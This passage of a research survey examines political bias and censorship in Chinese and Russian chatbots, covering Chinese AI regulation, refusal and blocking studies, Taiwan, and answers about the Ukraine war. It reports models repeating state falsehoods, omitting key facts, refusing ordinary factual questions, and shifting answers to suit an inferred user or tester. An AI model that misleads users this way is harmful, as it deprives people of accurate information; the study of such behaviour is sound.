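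The same paper cites Alibaba's report that earlier post-trained Qwen models helped filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining text and wrote some of it. Tuned models therefore partly shaped the "base" model's training text, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning.

A questionnaire can also pick up preferences in some base models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, in the training documents and the models' answers in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They could follow one model, OLMo 3, through several stages because its developers publish the data for each. Its base model already leaned the same way as the post-trained versions. The correlation between data and answers was 0.92 for the base model and its main pretraining text, and 0.96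 after the first step of post-training.

The post-training data was also much more lopsided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining text and by 6.3 to 1 in the data for the first step of post-training.

These correlations are less informative than they look. Each is based on only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets agree with each other almost perfectly (0.96 on average), so a model's stances would probably correlate about as well with a dataset it was not trained on. The study also covers only English text and does not examine state media. It is still evidence against the idea that base models are politically neutral in general.

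One of Bladon and Bent's results also suggests a role for pretraining. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most (+0.88) and "Bretherland" least (−1.03). Alibaba presumably never tuned Qwen to favour Zhaodong, so Qwen must have associated the name with China. It probably learned such associations in pretraining, even if its preference for China came later.

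### Why both findings can be true

Waight and colleagues varied the training text and gave every version the same post-training. Bladon and Bent did not vary the text and looked at what changed after post-training. Each study found that the stage it examined made a difference, but neither compared the two stages. The training text could therefore affect how models frame Chinese politics while post-training has a larger effect on other subjects, or on the same one.

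The questions were also very different. State media constantly discusses China's political system in standard phrases, so a model can answer "Is China an autocracy?" with wording that appears many times in its training text. Newspapers have not reported on Bladon and Bent's imaginary aircraft, so a model has to extend some general attitude to a new case. Learning the standard phrases for China's political system may do little to prepare it for that.

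Waight and colleagues also tested their versions only after post-training, so their experiment can't show whether the scripted news would have affected a forced choice before post-training. If the base model learns a way of describing China, and post-training makes it more likely to express a judgment, both studies would have found what they did. Bladon and Bent's title doesn't allow for this possibility, but their conclusion does, since it says that post-training introduced "or substantially amplified" the preferences.

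Neither paper seems to have drawn a direct reply, and neither was written in response to the other. Bladon and Bent don't cite Waight and colleagues, and they argue against older research that traced gender, racial and political bias to training text.

The answer probably depends on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their models more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, so the training text is the better explanation for that difference, although post-training could cause it by accident. For Qwen, the jump between the base and post-trained models makes Alibaba's tuning the likelier source of its preference in disputes between states, but nobody outside the company knows which step caused it or whether anyone intended it.

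### An experiment that could decide

Comparing Chinese-made with American-made models can't settle the question, because they differ in both pretraining and post-training. Researchers need to vary the two independently.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or later tuning. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and two sets of instructions, and trained each of the four combinations three times. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028, on a measure where 1 means the groups are perfectly separated.

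Neither score is high, and the pretrained models differed in architecture as well as training text. The instructions also had no national or political aim, whereas a company's post-training may well have one. The result therefore can't be applied to national slant, though the same experimental design could be used to study it.

To test whether national slant comes from the training text, researchers would pretrain the same small model twice from scratch, once on state media and once on an equal amount of other news in the same languages. Li and colleagues have made this easier by identifying the state media pages in FineWeb. Removing those pages wouldn't be enough, because most of the Chinese state's wording appears on other sites. The researchers would also have to search for copied text.

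The researchers would then train one copy of each pretrained model to imitate a Chinese company's answers and another copy to imitate an American company's. Each of the four combinations would need several runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would test the models before and after this post-training, in Chinese and English, on both domestic politics and disputes between states. Base models would need a test that suits them, such as comparing the probabilities they assign to two endings of the same news report.

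If the text matters more, the models trained on state media should remain more favourable to China after either kind of post-training. If post-training matters more, the answers should change with the post-training, whatever text the models were trained on earlier. State media might also make a difference only after Chinese-style post-training, which would mean the two interact. The result could easily differ by subject. For example, the text could determine how a model describes the Communist Party, while post-training determines which side it blames for a naval clash.

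Bladon and Bent suggest running their scenarios on models such as OLMo, whose developers release versions from successive stages of training. This cheaper test is already possible, and comparing the versions would show when a preference appears in that model. However, OLMo is American and couldn't reveal what Alibaba did to Qwen.

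## What do Chinese-made models refuse, omit or promote?

China regulates what public chatbots may write about politics, and companies such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, need official clearance before offering one to the Chinese public. These rules are an obvious reason for Chinese models to differ from others on political subjects, and most tests show that they do. The size of the measured difference depends on whether testers count refusals, false answers or agreement with the Chinese government, and a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

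### The rules for public chatbots

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) describe its main requirements in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law, as the Communist Party understands them. It also prohibits content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", harming the nation's image or undermining national unity. These terms are so broad that an accurate report on the detention of Uyghurs could count as harming the nation's image, so a cautious company may well block more than officials would ask for.

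Under Article 17, before a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people opens to the public, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC reported that 238 services completed this process in 2024. By November 2025, the register held 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* from CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

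A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out how to test a service. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial vendor, gives the pass marks. Assessors put 1,000 test questions to the service, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask 300 questions that the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Reviewers check 4,000 items of the training text by hand, and an automated check covers a further 10 percent sample, of which more than 98 percent must comply. The company must keep a library of forbidden keywords, with 10,000 entries by CEIAS's account, and update it weekly. The standard also includes a non-refusal rate, so a service presumably cannot pass by refusing every political question.

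The authorities present these rules as safety measures. The standard's introduction says generative AI has made life more convenient but has also created "a large number of new cybersecurity risks and challenges". The stated aims of the 2023 Measures include encouraging innovation and protecting privacy and public safety. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article from the party newspaper *Guangming Daily* whose title likewise presents the law as protecting the technology's healthy growth. CSET, by contrast, describes a draft of the standard as mainly an effort to prevent content the Party finds objectionable. This includes pornography, hate speech and defamation, which many governments restrict, but also criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

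Regulators check whether companies comply. Between April and July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It then reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies were blocking politically sensitive content more accurately. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement since then, driven by labeling requirements for AI-generated content and new industry-specific rules. The political rules of 2023 remain in force.

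Developers can also test their models' political answers themselves. China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press, reports that DeepSeek and Qwen have been tested on Chinese benchmarks that have not been used on Western models such as Llama. University researchers, not the regulator, seem to have written these benchmarks, so some of the pressure on models may come from a wider consensus about which answers are correct.

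### Public opinion guidance

The Party expects the media to frame news as well as suppress it. Its doctrine of "public opinion guidance" (*yulun daoxiang*) holds that news should lead the public towards an approved view. After a fatal dam collapse, for example, newspapers following the doctrine would report the event as a story about the rescue rather than leave it out, as they would under censorship alone.

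In *Guided Intelligence* (2026), Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for guidance in models from ten companies, some of which had built on another company's Chinese model. None was completely free of it. Guidance appeared in answers about religion, culture and China's reputation abroad, as well as on well-known sensitive subjects. Some Qwen models gave guided answers in English that they did not give in Chinese, although testers often assume that English answers are less political.

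China Media Project produced the report with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works to counter foreign influence campaigns. Both organisations have a professional interest in finding guidance, but they also have experience recognising it. The study is a qualitative search for known tactics, so it can show that guidance occurs but not how often. The finding that "none were completely free" of guidance would hold even if each company's models had given only one guided answer.

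### Refusals and wrong answers

To measure how often models withhold information, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model with the questions in random order. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Software counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

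In Chinese, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Year of test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models (GPT and Llama) | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

CEIAS gives a range of 30 to 60 percent for Chinese models, but that range leaves out ChatGLM. A sixfold difference between two Chinese models is too large to treat "Chinese" as a single category.

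The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even with refusals set aside. Some of their answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they failed to convey the key facts. Pan and Xu found three kinds:

- Refutation disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" to show that he was one.
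- Avoidance leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and instead described a government that manages the internet "in accordance with the law".
- Fabrication invents something. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

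The answer about Wei clearly shows source deference, since it treats official information as the test of who someone is. The answer about the Great Firewall is the closest to public opinion guidance. The answer about Liu could be an ordinary error, because a model trained on text that doesn't mention Liu might make up a biography. Pan and Xu acknowledge that some wrong answers may come from gaps in training text.

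About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 8 percent of BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's and 6 to 10 percent of the GPT models'. BaiChuan refused most questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. If its 8 percent is a share of all replies, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

### Is regulation the cause?

Training data, and not only the law, could make Chinese models differ from American ones. Chinese models learn from more Chinese text, which includes scripted news and lacks much of what censors have deleted. If that fully explained the difference, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more in Chinese, but that this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The comparison isn't decisive, because models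 carry some of what they learn in one language into others. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on scripted Chinese news, its English answers about China shifted too.

Chinese models might also refuse more often because their makers have different customers, less money or weaker technology. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with American models narrowed. Weaker technology would have affected both sets of questions. But censors have removed the sensitive subjects from the Chinese web, and the software counted "I do not know" as a refusal, so gaps in the models' training data could account for part of the pattern.

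A third clue is that the version of ChatGLM in the study, released before the 2023 Measures took effect, refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. But this is only one model, and its origin in academic research may explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. A stronger design would compare versions of the same model from before and after a rule change. Regulation is still the most likely explanation for much of the gap, because the CAC has reported that companies tightened their political filters during its campaign.

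Pan and Xu tested seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. All nine are now old, so the percentages for the Chinese chatbots shouldn't be quoted as the behaviour of current ones.

### Blocking outside the model

Pan and Xu sent their questions through developer interfaces, so ordinary users may encounter censorship that the study did not count. Ernie Bot, for instance, responds to some questions by suggesting a change of subject, then erases the conversation.

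In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five services for this kind of blocking in March 2025. They typed 80 potentially sensitive questions into each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's server. The recordings show what the server sent even when the screen displayed something else.

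The table gives the share of questions that each service blocked at least once:

| Service (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat (Baidu) | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Blocking varied far more by company than by language. The study counted only blocks by software outside the model. A question counted as unblocked even if the model itself declined to answer or recited the official position, so Doubao's low figures don't show that it answers freely.

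A service can block a question at the start, after a web search, or while the answer is appearing. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at the start when asked in Chinese, along with a question about "May 35th", a code for 4 June that Chinese internet users invented to evade censors. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but a separate filter then replaced it on the screen with a content warning.

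Blocks on questions were almost perfectly consistent, but blocks on answers varied between attempts. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked in all five attempts. A filter that reacts to particular words would explain this, since a model phrases its answer differently each time. A journalist who tries a question once on a Chinese app may therefore get a different result from the next user.

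An app and its downloadable model can therefore behave differently. Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids the company's filters but not what the model learned in pretraining and post-training. Developer interfaces may fall somewhere in between. In 2025, the research project SpeechMap got many error messages from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max and suspected an extra layer of censorship in the interface, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the community news site anoni.net.

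### What newer models do

Refusal has become a less reliable sign of a Chinese model. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) worked with Vals AI, a commercial model evaluator, to ask current models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

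Some Chinese models also criticised the government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and called such violations "extensively documented". Vals AI's chart appears to run from the most to the least pro-China model. DeepSeek R1, an older model, and Qwen3.8 Max come first, but the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro is below Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Vals AI counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority on a question of values, or describes the government positively from a liberal-democratic point of view. This definition is so broad that an accurate answer crediting the government with reducing poverty might well count. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, some results changed substantially, and models more often reasoned about what response a tester expected.

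The language effect found in earlier studies also appeared in these models. Most of them, Chinese and American, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov suspected that the models were inferring who their user was, so told some of them that a company in a particular country was using them. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Part of the language effect may therefore come from models adapting their answers to the user they infer.

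In another recent test, Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and a model judge marked 98 of the 113 sensitive ones (87 percent) as censored, according to the Chinese version of the anoni.net report. "Censored" can cover much more than a refusal, so the higher figure doesn't show that censorship has risen since Pan and Xu's 60 percent. Interpretic AI did not name the judge or say whether anyone had checked its decisions. It also publishes a version of Qwen with the censorship removed, so it benefits from a high figure for the original. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no replication of the test.

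Anyone can download Qwen3.8-27B. The 2023 Measures apply to services for the public in China, so they don't obviously require a company to censor a model that users download abroad. But a company that builds its Chinese service and its downloadable version from the same model will export some of the censorship anyway.

The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17 to 41 percent of their answers were balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Aleph Alpha competes with these companies for European customers, and an answer could fall short of "balanced" without being propaganda.

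When asked about the governments and leaders of several countries, an American model can refuse about as often as a Chinese one. In the updated audit by Waight and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent, according to the project's page *Model Audit*. When the leader wasn't Chinese, refusals often cited a policy of not interfering.

### Counting the Party's talking points

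The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, asks models questions and checks each answer against a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. A model's score is the average percentage of talking points that its answers agree with. For example, if a question about Xinjiang came with four talking points and the answer agreed with one, that answer would score 25 percent.

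In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The underlying rates were fairly low: DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the talking points 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The gap in English was therefore closer to twofold.

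CAISI has an interest in the outcome. In the same announcement, the Secretary of Commerce said the report proved "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to see the list of talking points before relying on the scores, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had by then expanded its list of questions and talking points, so these scores cannot be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones. On the new list, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

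Kimi scores 19 points higher on this measure in Chinese than in English. Its English score is 7, and scores can't fall below zero, so it can't exceed another developer's model by more than 7 points in English. Pan and Xu found the opposite pattern for refusals, which differed more between developers than between languages. These results could both be true if Chinese companies teach models the approved account mainly in Chinese, but this is a guess, and the studies used different models and questions.

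CAISI misleadingly labels its score a measure of censorship. A flat refusal contains no talking points, so a model that refused every question would presumably score zero and look uncensored.

There is no newer score for comparison. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring for capability and cost only. CAISI's joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking skills.

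### Taiwan and territorial disputes

NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, found that five Chinese models repeated pro-China falsehoods or failed to correct them 60 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. It tested the models on ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread in the first seven months of 2025. Some concerned Taiwan, which governs itself but which Beijing claims as part of China. One was that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has a mainland Chinese identity card, and another was that the United States had cut ties with Taiwan.

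NewsGuard's questions were factual, so it did not have to decide what a neutral account of Taiwan would be. But it tested only ten claims, and a model may fail to correct a recent rumour simply because it hadn't learned about it. The 60 percent figure is evidence of a developer effect only when compared with foreign models' results on the same ten claims. Unlike Vals AI and CAISI, NewsGuard found almost no difference between English and Mandarin. The small sample may be the reason, or models may handle specific rumours differently from general questions about politics.

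Taiwan's status is harder to test than a rumour. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a verifiable fact that the People's Republic has never exercised jurisdiction over Taiwan. That is correct, but Beijing's claim is about who ought to govern the island, and most governments word their positions on that question carefully. A test that scores any mention of Beijing's claim as bias would penalise an accurate description of the dispute.

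The official wording can also appear in responses to requests that aren't about politics. Vals AI gave models routine tasks and found that some, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Such wording does not necessarily come from Chinese state media, because the international standard for country codes also lists "Taiwan, Province of China". Users making a map or a drop-down menu have less reason to look for a political position than users asking about sovereignty.

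There is much less evidence on other territorial disputes. Ablove and colleagues included three questions about disputed sovereignty. Alibaba's Qwen service blocked two of them in English before the model could reply, but usually gave full answers in Chinese, possibly because Alibaba was more confident of getting the approved answer in that language. Baidu Chat accepted a question about tensions between the United States and China but repeatedly blocked its own answers, apparently because they mentioned disputes in the South China Sea, which the question had not.

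### The war in Ukraine

China is not a party to the war in Ukraine, so questions about the war can test whether a Chinese model also follows the official Chinese line on events abroad. Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the war and found that it inserted official Chinese positions without being asked for them. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, DeepSeek answered a question about the atrocities in Bucha by referring vaguely to international concern and adding that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

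The answer shifts attention from who killed the civilians to China's diplomacy without denying the massacre, as one would expect from public opinion guidance. A test for false statements would miss this shift. Russia Matters found something similar when DeepSeek blamed both armies for the war's continuation and left China off the list of countries that benefit.

Estonia borders Russia, belongs to NATO and regards China's support for Moscow as a threat, so its service had reason to look for answers like this one. A few striking replies from one model also can't show how often such insertions occur or whether other Chinese models make them. The language of the question also seems to matter. In Policy Genome's audit, DeepSeek was largely accurate about the war in English and Ukrainian, but some of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims.

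## How do Russian-made chatbots describe the war in Ukraine?

Russia's two best-known chatbots are Alice, from the technology company Yandex, and GigaChat, from Sberbank, the country's largest bank. For most of the war, Russia had no general law on AI models, but the companies were subject to wartime speech laws. Their only safe choices were to repeat the official account of the war or avoid discussing it, and testers have found Alice doing both.

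### Why a chatbot might keep quiet

Within days of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, the media regulator Roskomnadzor told Russian outlets to rely on official sources and to stop calling the event a war, an invasion or an attack. The approved term was "special military operation". In March, parliament made spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. It also introduced fines for "discrediting" the army, with prison for repeat offenders. Courts generally treat the Defence Ministry's version as true. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a livestream about the killings in Bucha.

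An accurate answer about Bucha is therefore dangerous for a Russian company. In 2024, Valery Fadeyev, the head of the president's human rights council, complained that domestic chatbots dodged the subject. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the answer was "the best thing we can do for now" because a bad answer would most likely have got the product banned, The Moscow Times reports.

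The officials did not agree on what they wanted instead. Fadeyev had expected "harsh" Western propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave the opinions of both sides, and he seemed to prefer that to silence. Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected to such balance and said a child who asks about Bucha "should have one answer". Earlier the same month, the former president Dmitry Medvedev had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about, among other things, US laws on seizing Russian assets. The chatbot's silence in 2024 protected Yandex, but these officials were not asking for it.

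A model is also unlikely to learn to give stock refusals about the war from Russian news, which covers it every day. Such refusals are therefore better evidence of a company's fears than of its model's training data.

### Refusals about politicians in six languages

The largest study that includes Russian models covers political figures, not the war. Noels and colleagues at Ghent University asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in each of the UN's six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) that the model supported. They collected 156,486 answers across 66 combinations of model and language. A language model used as a judge marked 3.3 percent of the answers, about 5,200, as refusals and another 8.8 percent as hallucinations because they didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary.

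The refusals followed different patterns in different models:

| Model | Languages with the most refusals | Birthplaces with the most refusals |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT, GigaChat (Russia) | Russian; for YandexGPT, also Spanish | Russia |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (China) | Arabic | China |
| Wenxiaoyan (China) | Similar in all | No clear home pattern |
| Mistral (France) | Arabic | No clear home pattern |
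| Claude, GPT-4o (US) | Chinese | No clear home pattern |
| Gemini with default filters (US) | High overall | US and other developed countries |

Only the Russian models clearly refused most often when asked in their home language, as one would expect if their makers were mainly worried about Russian law. Both often used stock replies. YandexGPT would reply that the internet has many sites with information on the topic and link to Yandex's search engine. It gave this reply to a question in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of a former US president, so its restrictions extended beyond Russian politics.

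Gemini's results are a reason not to read too much into the birthplace pattern. With its default filters on, Gemini refused most often about Americans and people from other rich countries, presumably because Google was being careful about elections and defamation rather than obeying a censor. A company can be cautious about politicians at home without any pressure from the state. (The study also lists different versions of Gemini for the two filter settings, so the filters may not account for the whole gap between them.)

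The omission results, which count only points that at least 80 percent of the models mention, are weaker. In English, the only language all the models share, 310 people born in "other developed countries" had at least one crime that most models mentioned, and GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9 percent of them. Only 9 of the 57 people born in China had such a crime, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

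Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT omitted the most information, but the shortness of their answers could explain much of that ranking. Their answers averaged between 1,011 and 1,155 tokens, while every other model averaged at least 1,687. Wenxiaoyan's results are still suggestive, because it seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted information about them. YandexGPT often did both, although most models in the study tended towards either refusal or omission.

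These results come from models available in late 2024. The Yandex model was YandexGPT 4 Lite, and the American ones included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced. The study is good evidence that Russian companies restricted political answers in Russian at that time, but it can't show how their products frame the war.

### Russian and Chinese red lines

A smaller test from January 2025 did include questions about the war. After the release of DeepSeek-R1, reporters at the independent Russian outlet Holod put sensitive questions about Russia and China to DeepSeek and YandexGPT, and Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* added GigaChat. All the answers below are to questions asked in Russian.

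| Subject | DeepSeek | Russian chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The war in Ukraine | Wrote that most countries hold Russia responsible, then gave Moscow's claim of threats from Ukraine and NATO | Both declined |
| The death of opposition leader Alexei Navalny | Gave the prison service's account and the accusations against the authorities | Both declined |
| Russia's political system | "Authoritarian or hybrid" | GigaChat declined |
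| Tiananmen Square, 1989 | Described the protests and the killings | GigaChat declined, then described them when asked about a photograph |
| Who Taiwan belongs to | "A part of the People's Republic of China" | GigaChat called the status disputed and gave both sides' positions |
| Xi Jinping and Winnie the Pooh | Called Xi a respected leader | GigaChat declined |

DeepSeek was frank about Russia but followed Beijing's official line on Taiwan. The Russian chatbots avoided Russian subjects altogether, and GigaChat avoided some Chinese ones too. Noels and colleagues similarly found that Russian models refused relatively often when asked about Chinese politicians. A Russian company may have little to fear from Beijing directly, but insulting the leader of Russia's most important partner could cause it trouble at home.

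GigaChat appears to filter questions about Tiananmen by keyword. It declined to describe the events when asked about them by name. It then explained the "Tank Man" photograph in detail, including the army's violence and China's censorship of the subject, but declined again when asked how many people had died. After repeated questions about Navalny, it told the user to try again in an hour.

Meduza calls the exercise "by no means scientific", and a few exchanges can't show how often a chatbot refuses. But YandexGPT gave essentially the same reply about the war and Navalny's death as it had given Noels and colleagues about Hunter Biden, so that reply probably came from a rule rather than chance.

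### Seven questions in three languages

A year later, another test found that Alice behaved quite differently in Russian. Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth* describes the audit his research group, Policy Genome, published in January 2026. He put seven questions to Alice, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

Alice refused to answer 86 percent of the questions in English but endorsed Kremlin claims in 86 percent of its Russian answers. It blamed Ukraine and the West for starting the war, called the Bucha massacre staged and said that Nazis govern in Kyiv. In Ukrainian, it usually either refused to answer or gave a pro-Kremlin answer, according to Nilsson-Julien in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin claims in 29 percent of its Russian answers and gave misleading facts in another 14 percent.

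These percentages are based on very few answers, because there were only seven questions. Alice endorsed six claims in Russian and refused six questions in English. DeepSeek endorsed two claims and was misleading once. The four American chatbots were 86 to 95 percent accurate, which would be 18 to 20 correct answers out of 21 across the three languages, so the best of the four gave about two more correct answers than the worst.

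Even if Alice's one remaining English answer had endorsed a Kremlin claim, the resulting six-to-one split between languages would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). The evidence that DeepSeek switches is much weaker. If it endorsed two claims in Russian and none in English, chance alone would produce a gap that large almost half the time (p = 0.46). A larger test is needed to tell whether DeepSeek has what Samokhodskyi calls a "Russian mode".

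The results also depend heavily on how the answers were graded. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* lists factual accuracy, propaganda inclusion, tone, consistency and safety behaviour as the things to assess, and several of these require judgement. For example, DeepSeek called the invasion a "special military operation" and Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup", and a grader has to decide whether using such terms amounts to endorsing them. Deciding one borderline case differently would halve DeepSeek's figure. Alice's grading is less open to dispute, because it called a documented massacre staged.

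The American chatbots endorsed no Kremlin claims in any language, and ChatGPT was the most accurate. Samokhodskyi criticizes them for false balance, such as Grok's answer that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". These models were almost certainly trained on a great deal of Russian state media too, yet they did not repeat the best-known false claims, even in Russian. Training on that text is evidently not enough to produce answers like Alice's, at least on subjects as well documented as Bucha.

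### The answer that disappeared

Samokhodskyi also made a screen recording of Alice changing its answer. When asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice first answered, correctly, that Russian forces were responsible, but seconds later it replaced this answer with a refusal.

Alice's deletion of an answer it had already written is the best evidence so far that it has an output filter. Post-training could have explained the identical stock replies that Alice gave Russia Matters in July 2026, but a model that has only learned to refuse doesn't write out the answer first. Alibaba's Qwen service did the same with a correct answer about who leads China.

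Samokhodskyi concludes that "the system knows the truth" and is "programmed to hide it". This reasonably describes the English exchange, but not the Russian answers. A filter that replaces answers with refusals can't make a chatbot assert that Bucha was staged, so the Russian claims must have come from the training text, post-training, hidden instructions that Yandex adds to each conversation, or pages that Alice found through Yandex's search engine.

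These possibilities have quite different implications. If Alice was summarising Russian search results, Yandex might never have decided what it should write about Bucha. If the claims came from post-training, somebody probably did. Asking the same seven questions in Russian with the search function switched off would be a cheap first step towards telling them apart. The audit's own methodology page is careful here and states that the goal is "not to prove intent or infer causality". The op-ed, which calls Alice an "information weapon", goes well beyond that. (The EU funded the research, and Samokhodskyi presented it at a NATO-supported panel.)

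### Why tests of Alice disagree

The language of the question explains part of the disagreement. The Policy Genome audit found refusals in English and advocacy in Russian, and Russia Matters, which asked only in English, found that Alice would not say who was to blame for the war. But language can't explain all of it, because YandexGPT also declined to discuss the war when asked in Russian in January 2025.

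Alice seems to have changed during that year. Yandex moved it to a new model, Alice AI, in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *«Лагает как скотина». «Алиса» от «Яндекса» поглупела после украинских ударов по дата-центрам* (2026). The new model could have brought new tuning, a looser filter in Russian, or both. Yandex might also have decided that repeating the official account was safer than saying nothing, since officials often complained about the silence. The timing fits, but nobody has compared the old and new versions on the same questions.

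The tests also differed in the products they covered and the wording of their questions. Noels and colleagues used YandexGPT 4 Lite, a small version of the model, without the Alice assistant. Policy Genome and Russia Matters tested Alice itself, which can have extra filters and web search. Asking who is responsible for the war seems to trigger a refusal in English more reliably than asking whether it is a war, to which Alice answered yes.

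Newer Russian chatbots still refuse some questions. In Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), a podcast episode released on 5 December, Anna Ryzhova of the University of Passau says that GigaChat and Alice AI refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin, such as whether he is a good leader. State media would readily answer that question. One possible reason the chatbots treat Putin differently from the war is that there is a detailed official account of the war to repeat, whereas any assessment of Putin in their own words might offend somebody.

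Ukrainian strikes damaged Russian data centres in October 2026, and users have since complained that Alice freezes, makes more search errors and sometimes doesn't respond at all, The Moscow Times reports. One user wrote that it answers only questions about the weather. A researcher who counts every missing answer as a refusal would now overstate how often Alice avoids political questions, so a current test needs some harmless questions for comparison.

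### What silence and advocacy achieve

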